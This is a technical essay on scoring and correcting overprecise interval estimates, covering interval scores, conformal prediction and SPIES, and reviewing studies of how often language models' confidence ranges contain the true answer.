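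*Overconfidence in interval estimates* (Soll and Klayman, 2004) uses a ratio to separate narrow ranges from inconsistent ones. The ratio is the average error that people's answers implied divided by the average error they actually made. A ratio of one means the ranges are wide enough on average, and a lower ratio means they are too narrow.

Coverage doesn't capture this distinction, because making half of a person's ranges too wide doesn't make up for making the other half too narrow. Suppose half of her 90% intervals are 50% wider than they should be and the other half are 50% narrower. If her errors are normally distributed, the wide intervals will contain the truth 99% of the time and the narrow ones 59% of the time, for an overall coverage of 79%. She looks overprecise, although her average width is exactly right. Her ratio is one, because the implied error is proportional to the width.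 Soll and Klayman found that such variability can contribute to the shortfall, but that the main cause was ranges that were too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they needed to be.

Yaniv and Foster used a simpler measure, the distance from the midpoint to the truth divided by the width of the range. A range contains the truth whenever this ratio is 0.5 or less. For well-calibrated 95% intervals and normal errors, the median ratio would be about 0.17, but the participants' medians averaged 1.08, about six times as much. To reach 95% coverage, however, the median participant would have needed ranges 17 times as wide rather than six, presumably because some errors were much larger than expected under a normal distribution. Evaluators who convert widths into implied errors should therefore check whether their conclusions depend on the error distribution they assume.

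### Quantile loss

To compare models, an evaluator needs a score that accounts for both the width of the intervals and the misses. The usual score combines two others, one for each end of the interval.

Suppose a respondent states that *q* is her *τ* quantile, where *τ* is 0.05 for the lower end of a 90% interval and 0.95 for the upper end. If the truth turns out to be *y*, her quantile loss is

(*τ* − 1[*y* < *q*]) × (*y* − *q*),

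where 1[*y* < *q*] equals 1 if the truth is below *q* and 0 otherwise. In other words, she loses *τ* times the distance if the truth is above *q*, and 1 − *τ* times the distance if it is below. For a 95% quantile, a truth that is ten units above costs 9.5 and a truth that is ten units below costs 0.5.

This is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster expects the lowest loss when she reports what she believes. Suppose she raises her 95% quantile by one unit. Her loss falls by 0.95 if the truth is above it and rises by 0.05 if the truth is below it. Raising it therefore lowers her expected loss as long as she thinks there is more than a 5% chance that the truth is higher still. She should stop when that chance is exactly 5%, which is by definition her 95% quantile. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) proves this for a large family of such scores.

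### The interval score

For a range from *l* to *u*, the interval score is

(*u* − *l*) + (2/*α*) × (the distance by which the range misses the truth),

where *α* is 1 minus the nominal level. The distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, *α* is 0.1, so each unit of width costs one point and each unit by which the range misses costs 20.

The interval score equals the sum of the two quantile losses multiplied by 2/*α*. If the truth is inside the range, the losses are (*α*/2)(*y* − *l*) at the lower end and (*α*/2)(*u* − *y*) at the upper end. They add up to (*α*/2)(*u* − *l*), and multiplying by 2/*α* leaves the width. If the truth is above the range, the sum is (*α*/2)(*u* − *l*) + (*y* − *u*), and multiplying by 2/*α* gives the width plus the penalty. The same argument works for a truth below the range. (Some papers, including the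 one by Bracher and colleagues, double the quantile loss and so divide the sum by *α* instead.)

The table shows both calculations for two 90% intervals when the truth is 230.

| Range | Loss at lower end | Loss at upper end | Sum × 20 | Width + penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 200 | 0.05 × 130 = 6.5 | 0.95 × 30 = 28.5 | 700 | 100 + 20 × 30 = 700 |
| 80 to 240 | 0.05 × 150 = 7.5 | 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 | 160 | 160 + 0 = 160 |

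Each quantile loss is proper, so their sum is too. If a respondent extends the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit, the extra width always adds one penalty point, but the extension removes 20 if the truth is above the range. Extending the interval therefore lowers her expected penalty until the chance that the truth is above it falls to one in 20, or 5%. The same is true at the lower end, so she can't improve her expected score by making the interval wider or narrower than her beliefs justify.

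If the narrow range in the table had contained the truth, it would have had the better (lower) score. With a truth of 150, for example, it would have scored 100 and the wide range 160. With a truth of 203, both would have scored 160. A single question is therefore a poor guide to which respondent gives better ranges, so evaluators average the score over many questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that these averages are directly comparable only if all respondents answered the same questions, since some sets are harder to predict than others.

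The nominal level also determines the penalty for a miss. At a nominal level of 90%, the two estimates of United Nations membership would score 190 for "140–150" and 250 for "50–300", which agrees with most people's preference. At 95%, the multiplier is 40 instead of 20, and the scores are 370 and 250, which reverses the ranking. An evaluator should tell the model which level she will use, because it's unfair to score a range at a level she didn't ask for.

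She can also split the average score into three parts, as Bracher and colleagues recommend: the interval's width, the penalty for true values above it and the penalty for those below it. They did this for two statistical models that forecast influenza in the United States one week ahead during the 2016–17 season. The models' intervals were about equally wide on average, but one model, SARIMA, had larger penalties and a worse overall score. Coverage alone would have made SARIMA seem better calibrated, because its 80% intervals contained the true value 88% of the time, while the other model's always did.

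### Quantities of very different size

A test might ask for both the population of a country and the number of goals in a football season. In an ordinary average, the country would decide the result, because a good range for its population might be a million people wide. Evaluators can avoid this by taking logarithms of the bounds and the truth before they compute the score. For a 90% interval, the logarithmic score is

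(ln *u* − ln *l*) + 20 × (the distance by which the range misses, in logarithms).

The range of 100 to 200 now scores 0.69 for its width, because its upper end is twice its lower end, and 2.80 for missing the truth, which is 15% above its upper end. The total is 3.49. The range of 80 to 240 scores 1.10. Multiplying the truth and both ranges by a million would not change these scores.

As Qin and Andriushchenko point out, the logarithmic score is also proper, meaning that the respondent still does best to report her true quantiles. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of numbers, so if there is a 5% chance that the truth is above 240, there is a 5% chance that its logarithm is above ln 240.

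The ordinary score measures absolute errors and the logarithmic score measures relative ones, so the choice between them depends on which errors matter. The choice can also change how models rank, as it did noticeably for COVID-19 models in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*. Bracher and colleagues argue against using relative errors for forecasts of deaths, because predicting 200 deaths when there are 400 is a more serious mistake than predicting two when there are four. But in a test of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, a question usually shouldn't count more just because its answer is a large number, so the logarithmic version seems the better default.

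Scoring on a log scale requires positive numbers. A lower bound of zero would get an infinitely bad score, even when zero is a sensible bound, and quantities such as profits or temperatures can be negative. The evaluator can score such questions separately on the ordinary scale. Percentages are often easier to score that way too, because they all have the same limits.

### Telling overprecision from ignorance

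A poor interval score doesn't by itself show that a model is overprecise, because a model with little information about a subject that gives suitably wide ranges will also score badly.

Consider three invented models that give 90% intervals for the same set of quantities. The first model's errors have a standard deviation of 100, and its intervals are wide enough to allow for them. The second model's errors have a standard deviation of only 50, but its intervals are half as wide as they should be. The third has the same spread of errors as the second and intervals of the right width for that spread, but its guesses are on average 70 too low. The long-run results below assume normally distributed errors, with widths and scores rounded to the nearest ten.

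| | Ignorant | Too narrow | Misplaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average width | 330 | 80 | 160 |
| Coverage | 90% | 59% | 60% |
| Share of misses with the truth above the range | 50% | 50% | Over 99% |
| Interval score | 410 | 310 | 450 |
| Score after changing widths to reach 90% coverage | 410 | 210 | 320 |
| Score after removing the average error in the centres | 410 | 310 | 210 |

The second model is overprecise but has the best score, because its estimates are accurate enough to make up for its narrow ranges. The first model's score is 100 points worse, even though it isn't overprecise. An evaluator who looked only at the interval score would draw the wrong conclusion about whether each model is overprecise.

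Coverage separates the first model from the other two, but it is almost the same for the second and third. Both of these are overprecise, but they need different corrections. Widening the second model's ranges improves its score by 100 points, while moving them gains nothing. Either change improves the third model's score, but moving the ranges helps much more. Ranges are therefore most clearly too narrow when coverage is below the nominal level, misses fall on both sides, and widening the ranges improves the score.

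Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, widened the ranges given by three small commercial models. They asked estimation questions with answers in powers of ten, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³), so their interval score was already logarithmic. They used one set of 500 questions to work out how far to move both ends of a model's ranges outward to reach the nominal coverage, then made the same adjustment on another 500 questions. This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses past errors to correct the width of new ranges.

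The average interval score fell by 25% for 90% intervals and by 59% for 99% intervals. A model's ignorance alone can't explain this improvement, because widening intervals that already allow for that ignorance worsens their expected score. Testing on a separate set of questions also matters, because an adjustment usually looks better on the questions used to produce it. But Epstein and colleagues moved both ends by the same amount, so some of the improvement could have come from misplaced centres, as it does for the third model in the table. The figure for 99% intervals also depends heavily on the worst misses, because each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 200 points to its score.

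Correct coverage over a whole test doesn't rule out overprecision on some questions. Gneiting and Raftery illustrate this with a simulated quantity that is much harder to predict at some times than at others. They tested three ways of making 95% intervals on 100,000 forecasts each, and all three had about 95% coverage.

| Method | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|
| True 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles for each forecast | 4.00 | 4.8 |
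| The same interval every time | 5.45 | 8.0 |
| Narrowest average width that keeps 95% coverage | 3.79 | 5.3 |

(The scores are half the printed ones, which seem to be double what the formula gives, and lower is better.)

The third method achieves its low average width by shrinking the range to a single point when the quantity is hardest to predict and a useful range would have to be very wide. It offsets those misses by covering more of the other cases. Its average width and coverage both look excellent, but its interval score is worse than that of the true quantiles.

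A language model could similarly be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, and still reach 90% coverage overall. To check for this, an evaluator can sort the ranges by relative width, such as the upper bound divided by the lower, and compute the coverage of each group. With 1,000 unrelated questions in ten equal groups, the standard error is three percentage points per group. She should not sort by the true answers, as Qin and Andriushchenko did when they reported that coverage fell for very large quantities. Questions with very large answers include many where the truth was higher than anyone had reason to expect, so even a well-calibrated model will tend to miss more of them.

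## What interval tests have found in language models

When people give 90% intervals, typically 30% to 60% of them contain the true value. Language models' intervals also usually contain the true value less often than they should, but the size of the shortfall varies widely. In one study, 79% of a model's 90% intervals contained the true value. In another, only 6% of a model's 95% intervals did. Some of this variation comes from differences between models, but much of it comes from the questions they were asked.

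### Four tests of models from 2023 to early 2026

In *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) and GPT-4o-mini (2024) on 6,926 questions with numerical answers, drawn from existing tests of finance, medicine and a broad mix of academic subjects. They asked the models for ranges at five nominal confidence levels from 60% to 95%. The table shows how many ranges contained the answer at three of these levels.

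| Questions and model | 60% level | 80% level | 95% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance, GPT-3.5-turbo | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Finance, GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Medicine, GPT-3.5-turbo | 49% | 49% | 48% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 61% | 60% |
| Academic, GPT-3.5-turbo | 60% | 59% | 59% |
| Academic, GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 68% | 67% |

All the 95% ranges look badly overprecise. But GPT-4o-mini's 60% ranges contained the right answer almost exactly 60% of the time on medical questions, and more often than that on academic questions. When the researchers told it to reason step by step, its coverage on the academic questions rose to about 80% at every confidence level. It was then underprecise by about 20 points at the 60% level and overprecise by about 15 points at the 95% level, so whether the model counts as overprecise depends on which level a researcher chooses.

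Epstein and colleagues tested three commercial models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o-mini, on FermiEval, a benchmark of powers-of-ten estimation questions. Each model had to give its range in whole powers of ten. On average, the models' 99% ranges contained the answer to about 65% of the 500 test questions.

*Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, most of them from the second half of 2025. The 400 questions covered personality traits, health in the United States, health in other countries, and the American job market. A typical question asked what percentage of people in Germany are extremely high in conscientiousness. The researchers calculated the answers from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have read them. The models' 95% ranges contained the true value 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and how much reasoning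 it did.

Coverage was much higher than this on *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko's set of 1,000 news forecasts. They asked eleven models, released between mid-2025 and early 2026, for 90% ranges and let them search about 320,000 earlier news articles. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest coverage at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest at 61.5%. If the questions are independent, the standard error is at most about 1.5 percentage points, so chance can't explain any model's shortfall from 90%.

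### Why the results differ so much

The four studies used different nominal levels, but this explains little of the variation in their results. If errors are normally distributed and centered on zero, 79% coverage at a nominal 90% means the ranges are about three quarters of the right width. FermiEval's 65% coverage at a nominal 99% means they are just over a third of the right width. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's 42.6% coverage at a nominal 95% implies less than a third.

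Researchers also gave Opus 4.5 the news test. When it had no search and was given only the question and some background information, its 90% ranges contained the correct answer between 65% and 73% of the time. The model was the same, so the large difference must come from the questions and how the researchers asked them.

News forecasts often have an obvious starting point. For a question about the worldwide shortfall in silver supply in 2025, a model that knows the figures for earlier years can build a range around them. Some answers were also nearly settled in advance. One question asked how many deaths officials would have confirmed by October 2025 from an Air India crash in June, and the models could search news up to August. It is much harder to find a starting point for estimating the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious.

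Access to search matters less than one might expect, and it helped the weaker models most. GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had slightly lower coverage with search than with background information alone. Coverage was about 86% on questions where the models searched for one round and 65% where they searched for five, probably because they searched longer on harder questions. In a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search more than doubled Claude Sonnet 4.5's typical error.

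Some questions lacked information the model needed. Bahaj and colleagues took their finance questions from a test in which the reader works from a company's financial report, but the prompt they describe contains only instructions and the question. If the models never saw the reports, they were guessing, which would explain coverage as low as 6%. The medical and academic questions appeared without their multiple-choice options, which can show what kind of number is wanted. The question about conscientiousness doesn't define "extremely high".

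A model that can't tell which company a question is about should give a very wide range or decline to answer. But these questions mainly test whether a model notices that it lacks information, rather than how well it judges how far off a reasonable estimate might be.

The request may also have been ambiguous. Hobor and colleagues asked for "a 95% confidence interval" around a survey statistic. To a statistician, this usually means the margin of error that comes from surveying a limited number of people. If 20% of 500 people give some answer, that margin is about 3.5 percentage points either side. A model that reported a typical survey margin would have interpreted the question reasonably, but its range would have been far too narrow to reflect its uncertainty about the true value. Nobody has tested how much of the shortfall this explains. An evaluator could find out by asking instead for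 two numbers that the model is 95% sure the true value lies between.

A different weakness of FermiEval is that its official answers are rough estimates. One question asks for the force on a tennis ball served at 120 miles an hour but doesn't specify how long the racket touches the ball, which affects the force. If the official answer is off by a power of ten, a sensible range can miss it. Errors in the official answers may therefore explain some of the 35% of ranges that missed.

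Finally, models don't always answer, and coverage counts only the questions they do answer. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave no usable answer to about a quarter of the questions, mostly because it declined or asked for clarification. That is often a sensible response to a vague question, but the questions that remain are easier. DeepSeek's reasoning model, when given a small reasoning budget, left 89% of the questions unanswered because it ran out. Its typical error on the rest was 6%, compared with 24% when it answered everything.

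### Whether models widen their ranges on request

If a model's uncertainty follows a normal distribution, its 95% ranges should be more than twice as wide as its 60% ranges. But Bahaj and colleagues found almost no correlation between the confidence level they asked for and the width of the range (between about −0.01 and 0.01 in every condition).

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The answers run from single digits to trillions, so a few enormous ranges dominate the calculation. The correlation could still have been close to zero even if a model had doubled the width of every range when going from the 60% to the 95% level. The flat coverage in the table is much better evidence, because ranges twice as wide should have contained many more answers.

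The prompt may have contributed to this. As printed, it seems to define the bounds incorrectly. For a 95% range, it gives the answer a 52.5% chance of being below the lower bound, instead of 2.5%. If the models received this version, their instructions were contradictory. But GPT-4o-mini's coverage was also nearly flat on FermiEval, whose prompt had no such mistake. Its coverage there was 63%, 59% and 64% for nominal levels of 90%, 95% and 99%.

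Qin and Andriushchenko asked three newer models, all from late 2025, for ranges at 80%, 90% and 95% confidence. GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro all gave wider ranges at higher confidence levels, but they didn't widen them enough, so coverage fell further short of the requested level as that level rose.

When the prompt asked for 90% intervals, GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3%, compared with 68.2% when the prompt stated no level. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 73.6% and 67.0%. Both models' interval scores also improved by about a third, so the better coverage outweighed the extra width. These two models, both from early 2026, therefore adjusted their ranges in the right direction when given a confidence level, so the older models' flat coverage isn't a fixed property of language models.

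### Does a model see only part of its own uncertainty?

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation for flat coverage called the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model has information that supports a full probability distribution for the answer, but uses only a slice of that distribution each time it responds. The slice starts at a random point and contains a share β of the total probability. The model then gives the correct quantiles of the slice, as though the slice were the whole distribution.

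The coverage this predicts follows in a few steps. Suppose the slice starts at the point with a share *i* of the probability below it, so it runs from *i* to *i* + β. For a nominal level of 1 − α, the model leaves a share α/2 of the slice below its lower bound and the same share above its upper bound. In the full distribution, the lower bound is therefore at *i* + βα/2, and the upper bound is at *i* + β − βα/2. The probability between them is

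β − βα = β(1 − α).

If the full distribution is well calibrated, this is also the expected coverage. (The appendix to the paper prints (1 − α)/β at this step, but that can't be right, because it would exceed 100% for the values here.)

As the nominal level approaches 100%, predicted coverage approaches β. The 99% ranges in FermiEval had about 65% coverage, which suggests a β of about 0.65. The table compares the resulting predictions with GPT-4o-mini's coverage.

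| Nominal level | Predicted coverage, β = 0.65 | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 58.5% | 63% |
| 95% | 61.8% | 59% |
| 99% | 64.4% | 64% |

With 500 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points, so the predictions are roughly compatible with the results. But the theory predicts a steady rise of about six points, while the observed figures fall and then rise. A constant 62% would fit them at least as well. The three levels are too close together to distinguish a slice of fixed size from a model that ignores the level.

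The results from Bahaj and colleagues are a better test because they include much lower confidence levels and the same model, GPT-4o-mini. On the academic questions, its 95% ranges had 67% coverage, which implies a β of about 0.71. With that β, its 60% ranges should have had 42% coverage, but they had 69%. No value of β can explain this, because a slice can't contain more than the whole distribution, so the theory never allows coverage above the nominal level. A simpler explanation for this model is that the confidence level in the prompt hardly affected the range.

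The theory also makes a prediction about repeated questions. If each response sees a different slice, then several ranges for the same question should be in different places and together cover much more of the distribution. Bahaj and colleagues combined three of GPT-4o-mini's ranges for each question by taking the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound. Three random starting points span, on average, half of the space available to them, so the combined range should cover

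(1 − β)/2 + β(1 − α).

I chose β separately for each subject to match the coverage of single 95% ranges.

| Questions | One range | Three combined, predicted | Three combined, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 21% | 60% | 36% |
| Medicine | 60% | 79% | 71% |
| Academic | 67% | 82% | 76% |

Combining GPT-4o-mini's ranges helped in all three subjects, but less than the theory predicts. The ranges seem to have varied too little between responses, so the model repeated many of its errors each time.

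Epstein and colleagues propose a remedy based on the theory. An evaluator would ask the same question many times, then form a 90% range from the 5% quantile of all the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of all the upper bounds. The researchers prove mathematically that this would recover the right range for any β if the theory were correct. They don't test the method, and repeating the question can't correct an error that a model makes every time.

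### Larger models and longer reasoning

Larger models usually have better coverage. In the study by Hobor and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's 95% ranges contained the truth 42.6% of the time, compared with 9.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model from the same family. GPT-5.2's coverage was 20.0%, compared with 14.8% for a smaller GPT-5 model.

Opus's better coverage could come from its more accurate estimates, so it doesn't show that larger models are better judges of their own uncertainty. Opus's typical error was about 23% of the true value, and Haiku's was about 90%. If the two had given equally wide ranges, Opus would still have had much better coverage. To isolate overprecision, an evaluator would have to compare the width of each model's ranges with the width its errors required.

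*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well six models from 2024 and 2025 could estimate statistics about salaries, companies and health. Larger models and reasoning models tended to score better, but the score rewards accurate estimates as well as appropriate uncertainty, so part of the improvement could come from knowledge alone.

Qin and Andriushchenko report that newer OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models had better coverage than their predecessors, but some of the gains were very small. GPT-5.4's coverage was 75.3%, compared with 74.6% for GPT-5.1, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-5.1 also had the better interval score.

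The evidence on reasoning is more mixed. Hobor and colleagues ran nine of their models at low, medium and high reasoning effort, where those settings were available. Overall, the models gave somewhat wider ranges relative to their estimates at higher effort, but their coverage didn't clearly improve. Some models seemed to do better at low effort, but only because they had answered fewer and easier questions.

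Qin and Andriushchenko varied reasoning effort on the version of their test that gave models background information but no search, and found gains for some models.

| Coverage of 90% ranges | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 77.1% | 78.4% | 76.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 65.4% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.1% | – | 65.0% |

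If we treat each figure as coming from a separate sample of 1,000 questions, only Opus 4.5 improved by clearly more than chance would explain. The smaller gains for Sonnet and Gemini may still be real, because each model answered the same questions at every setting and their interval scores also improved.

Hobor and colleagues also tested three of these four models, so a difference in models can't easily explain why the results disagree. The difference in questions probably matters more. A model can use a paragraph of background about a forecast to work through what might change, but longer reasoning gives it no new information when it has to recall an obscure health statistic.

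Epstein and colleagues suggest that reasoning could even make overprecision worse, because a model that has written out one line of argument may disregard the alternatives. Neither study found that this happens in general, but it may still happen on questions where the first line of argument is wrong.

### Models released since mid-2026

Researchers have given newer models different tests, so the results can't be compared directly with the earlier ones. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including a Claude Fable model and GPT-5.6 Sol, on simulated worlds. One world was a strategy game in which five computer-controlled civilisations compete. The researchers paused each game, described its state to the models, and asked about quantities later in the game. They then ran the game 1,000 times from the same point. This gave a spread of possible outcomes for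 each question, whereas most forecasting tests have only one outcome to check.

The ranges from the 5% to the 95% quantile contained between 22% and 77% of the outcomes, when they should have contained 90%. Narrow ranges probably explain only part of this shortfall, because the models also underestimated how strongly most quantities grew after the pause. For forecasts 150 turns ahead, 55.8% of outcomes were above the models' 75% quantile, which only 25% should exceed.

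Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles cases in American states. In forecasts made twenty weeks ahead, 82.3% of outcomes were above the models' 75% quantile. The strategy-game results might understate what the newest models can do, because the researchers used the lowest reasoning setting each model supported.

In *CausalDS*, Leban, Saarinen and Sun (2026) gave AI agents invented data sets and had them estimate quantities such as the effect of irrigation on soil erosion. The agents could write and run code, so they calculated their ranges from data instead of relying on memory. Their 95% ranges still contained the true value only 39% of the time overall, and 46% of the time for GPT-6 Astra. In 72% of the misses, the range was reasonably well centred but too narrow.

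An agent that knows how to calculate a confidence interval can still be overprecise. The standard formulas account for the limited size of a sample, but not for the chance that the analyst chose the wrong method. Many of the data sets also contained noisy measurements in place of important variables, and an agent that treated these as exact would get too narrow a range.

*Argo-Bench* (2026) tests agents on the kind of data work that large companies do. Across 4,553 sets of forecasts, the agents' 80% ranges contained the outcome 44.8% of the time. This result is less precise than it looks from the number of forecasts, because they all come from one simulated world and many share the same outcomes. For example, 46 of 47 ranges for staff pay in June contained the true value, compared with the 38 expected at the 80% level. But all 47 were forecasts of the same figure, so they provide little more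 evidence than one forecast would.

The agents were compared with a simple forecast that assumed nothing would change. In 32 series where both comparisons were possible, the simple forecast's 80% range contained the outcome 66% of the time, while the agents' ranges contained it 44.7% of the time. Both were overprecise, but the agents were more so.

### Correcting the ranges afterwards

Asking a model to reconsider its ranges can lower their coverage. Bahaj and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini several of its earlier ranges for a question and asked it to propose a better one. Averaged over the five levels, coverage fell in all three subjects, including from 60% to 51% on medicine and from 68% to 59% on the academic questions.

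Conformal prediction works much better because it uses the model's actual errors. An evaluator needs a set of *n* calibration questions whose answers she knows. For each one, she compares the truth, *y*, with the model's range from *L* to *U* and computes

*s* = the larger of *L* − *y* and *y* − *U*.

This is the distance by which the range missed, and it is negative if the range contained the truth. She sorts the scores from lowest to highest and finds the one in position

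*k* = (1 − α)(*n* + 1), rounded up.

Call this score *q*. For every new question, she changes the model's range to

[*L* − *q*, *U* + *q*].

For example, if *q* is 2 on FermiEval, a range from 10³ to 10⁵ becomes 10¹ to 10⁷. If the model's original ranges were too wide, *q* is negative and the correction narrows them.

The method works because the score of a new question of the same kind is equally likely to fall in any of the *n* + 1 possible positions, from lowest to highest. The chance that this score is no higher than *q* is therefore at least *k*/(*n* + 1), which is at least 1 − α. Whenever the score is no higher than *q*, the new range contains the truth. This result doesn't depend on how the model produced its ranges or whether its errors follow a normal distribution.

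On FermiEval, the correction brought coverage close to the nominal level for all three commercial models. It also improved their interval scores, as described in the previous section, so the extra width was worthwhile. But at very high confidence levels, the correction depends on a few extreme errors. With 500 calibration questions, a 99% range uses the 496th-lowest score, so only four questions have higher scores. One or two badly wrong answers in the official key could change the correction considerably.

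Hobor and colleagues needed a different version because their questions mixed percentages with salaries in the thousands, and adding the same amount to every range would make no sense. They divided each error by the width of the model's range:

*s* = |*y* − estimate| / (*U* − *L*).

The corrected range extends *q* times the original width on either side of the estimate, with *q* typically between 2 and 5. This makes the new range four to ten times as wide as the original, although Hobor and colleagues describe it as two to five times as wide. With this correction, coverage came close to 95% for most combinations of model, effort and subject.

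They also recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each model and subject, but 95% ranges need at least 19. With 15, the formula requires the sixteenth-smallest error, which doesn't exist, so only an infinitely wide range would guarantee the coverage. Even with 30, the most that Hobor and colleagues had in any group, the formula uses the largest error, so a single unusual question determines the correction for all the others.

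The correction adjusts the ranges but doesn't change the model, which will give similarly narrow ranges on new questions. The guarantee applies only to the average across questions, so the corrected ranges may still be too narrow on the subjects where the model is least accurate and people most need a warning.

Widening both sides of an interval equally also makes it wider than necessary when estimates are consistently too low. On the American health questions in the study by Hobor and colleagues, for example, the models' median estimate was 18.0%, while the median true value was 40.3%.

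Conformal prediction can also fail when conditions change. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026), coverage was 90.0%, as intended, under the original conditions, but fell to 73.9% when the models faced unanimous pressure towards a wrong answer, which hadn't been present during calibration. Coverage could also fall if an evaluator calibrates a model's ranges on questions about salaries and then uses the correction for questions about disease, or keeps using it after the developer has updated the model.

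## Asking for probabilities over the whole range of answers

Conformal prediction corrects a model's ranges after the model gives them. Some psychologists have instead tried to get better ranges by changing the question. They show people the whole range of possible answers, divided into parts, and ask how likely each part is to contain the correct answer.

Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, call their version of this method Subjective Probability Interval Estimates (SPIES). They suspected that the ranges people give are too narrow partly because people don't think of extreme values. Someone who has to give a probability to every part of the full range of answers can't overlook extreme values.

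### From probabilities to an interval

Suppose the question is when a certain bridge opened. The evaluator divides the years from 1900 to 2000 into five parts, and the respondent gives each part a probability. The probabilities must add up to 100%.

| | 1900–1920 | 1920–1940 | 1940–1960 | 1960–1980 | 1980–2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 5% | 15% | 45% | 25% | 10% |
| Running total | 5% | 20% | 65% | 90% | 100% |

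The central 90% interval runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile. The running total reaches 5% in 1920, so the interval starts there. The total is 90% in 1980, and the last part holds the other 10%. If the probability is spread evenly within each part, the total reaches 95% halfway through the last part, in 1990. The interval is therefore 1920–1990.

The evaluator can compute an interval at any other confidence level from the same answers. For example, the central 50% interval runs from about 1942 to 1968. Intervals computed this way always widen as the level rises, whereas GPT-4o-mini didn't seem to adjust its ranges to the level when researchers asked for them directly.

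Haran and colleagues computed their intervals differently. They started with the most likely part and added neighbouring parts until another whole part would have taken the total above 90%. They then added just enough of the more likely neighbour to reach 90%. In the example, this method starts with 1940–1960, adds 1960–1980 and 1920–1940 to reach 85%, and then adds half of 1980–2000, which again gives 1920–1990.

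The two methods can give different intervals when beliefs are lopsided. If the five probabilities are 50, 30, 10, 5 and 5%, the original method gives 1900–1960 and leaves the remaining 10% above the interval. The central interval is 1902–1980. The original method's interval is 18 years narrower, but if the respondent's probabilities are correct, its expected interval score is 100, compared with 89 for the central one (lower is better). An evaluator who uses the interval score should therefore compute the central interval.

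### Three experiments with people

Haran and colleagues compared SPIES with ordinary 90% intervals in three experiments. In the first, 103 people in Pittsburgh estimated the city's high temperature one month ahead, using both methods. In the second, 116 online workers made the same estimate for Washington, DC, each using only one method. In the third, 334 people estimated when 16 American presidents were first elected, using SPIES for eight of them and ordinary intervals for the other eight.

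| Share of 90% intervals containing the truth | Ordinary intervals | SPIES |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh | 73.8% | 88.3% |
| Temperature in Washington | 29.2% | 73.9% |
| Election years | 54.3% | 76.9% |

The people in Pittsburgh also separately estimated their 5% and 95% quantiles. The resulting intervals contained the true answer 73.8% of the time, which was no better than ordinary intervals.

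Haran and colleagues conclude that SPIES eliminated overprecision in the first experiment, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The actual temperatures were all between 67°F and 73°F, so the 103 estimates amount to little more than one question. The election years are a better test because they were spread across the century. SPIES did much better than ordinary intervals there too, but its coverage was still 13 percentage points too low.

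In all three experiments, the midpoints of the SPIES intervals were no closer to the truth than those of ordinary intervals, so the improvement seems to have come mainly from width. SPIES intervals for the election years averaged 36 years wide, and ordinary ones 18. If people's errors were normally distributed, doubling the width of every ordinary interval would have raised coverage from 54% to about 86%, more than SPIES achieved. The true figure would probably be lower, because real errors are often more extreme than in a normal distribution. Still, the experiments don't show that SPIES did more than widening ordinary intervals would.

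The Washington experiment also tested whether the choice of parts matters. The scale covered either 100 or 200 degrees and had either ten or twenty parts, plus an open-ended part at each end. All four versions gave better coverage than ordinary intervals. When the parts were ten degrees wide, the length of the scale made almost no difference to the width of people's intervals, which averaged 33.4 degrees on the short scale and 33.5 on the long one.

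Narrower parts did lead to narrower intervals. People who saw twenty parts gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, while people who saw ten used 4.2, but each of the twenty parts was only half as wide. Coverage didn't clearly differ between the four versions, but with an average of only 23 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

Haran and colleagues also report that the method changed how people answered later questions. Ordinary intervals for election years averaged 15.6 years when people gave them first and 20.8 years when they gave them after using SPIES. The researchers took this as evidence that SPIES had taught people to consider more possibilities.

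### Judging a range instead of producing one

SPIES may work partly because people judge ranges that somebody else has chosen. In two experiments, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that people were overconfident when they produced intervals. The overconfidence almost disappeared when people estimated the probability that the same intervals contained the answer.

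Winman and colleagues turned this into a procedure for finding a 90% interval. The researcher shows a range around a starting value, and the person states the probability that the range contains the true answer. If she says 97%, the next range is narrower, and if she says 70%, it is wider. They continue until she says 90%. These intervals were less overprecise than the ones people produced directly. But according to Haran and colleagues, people went back to giving narrow ranges when the format changed.

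*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) describes the same contrast between realistic probability judgments and badly overconfident intervals. A possible explanation is naive sampling, in which people recall a few similar cases and treat them as representative.

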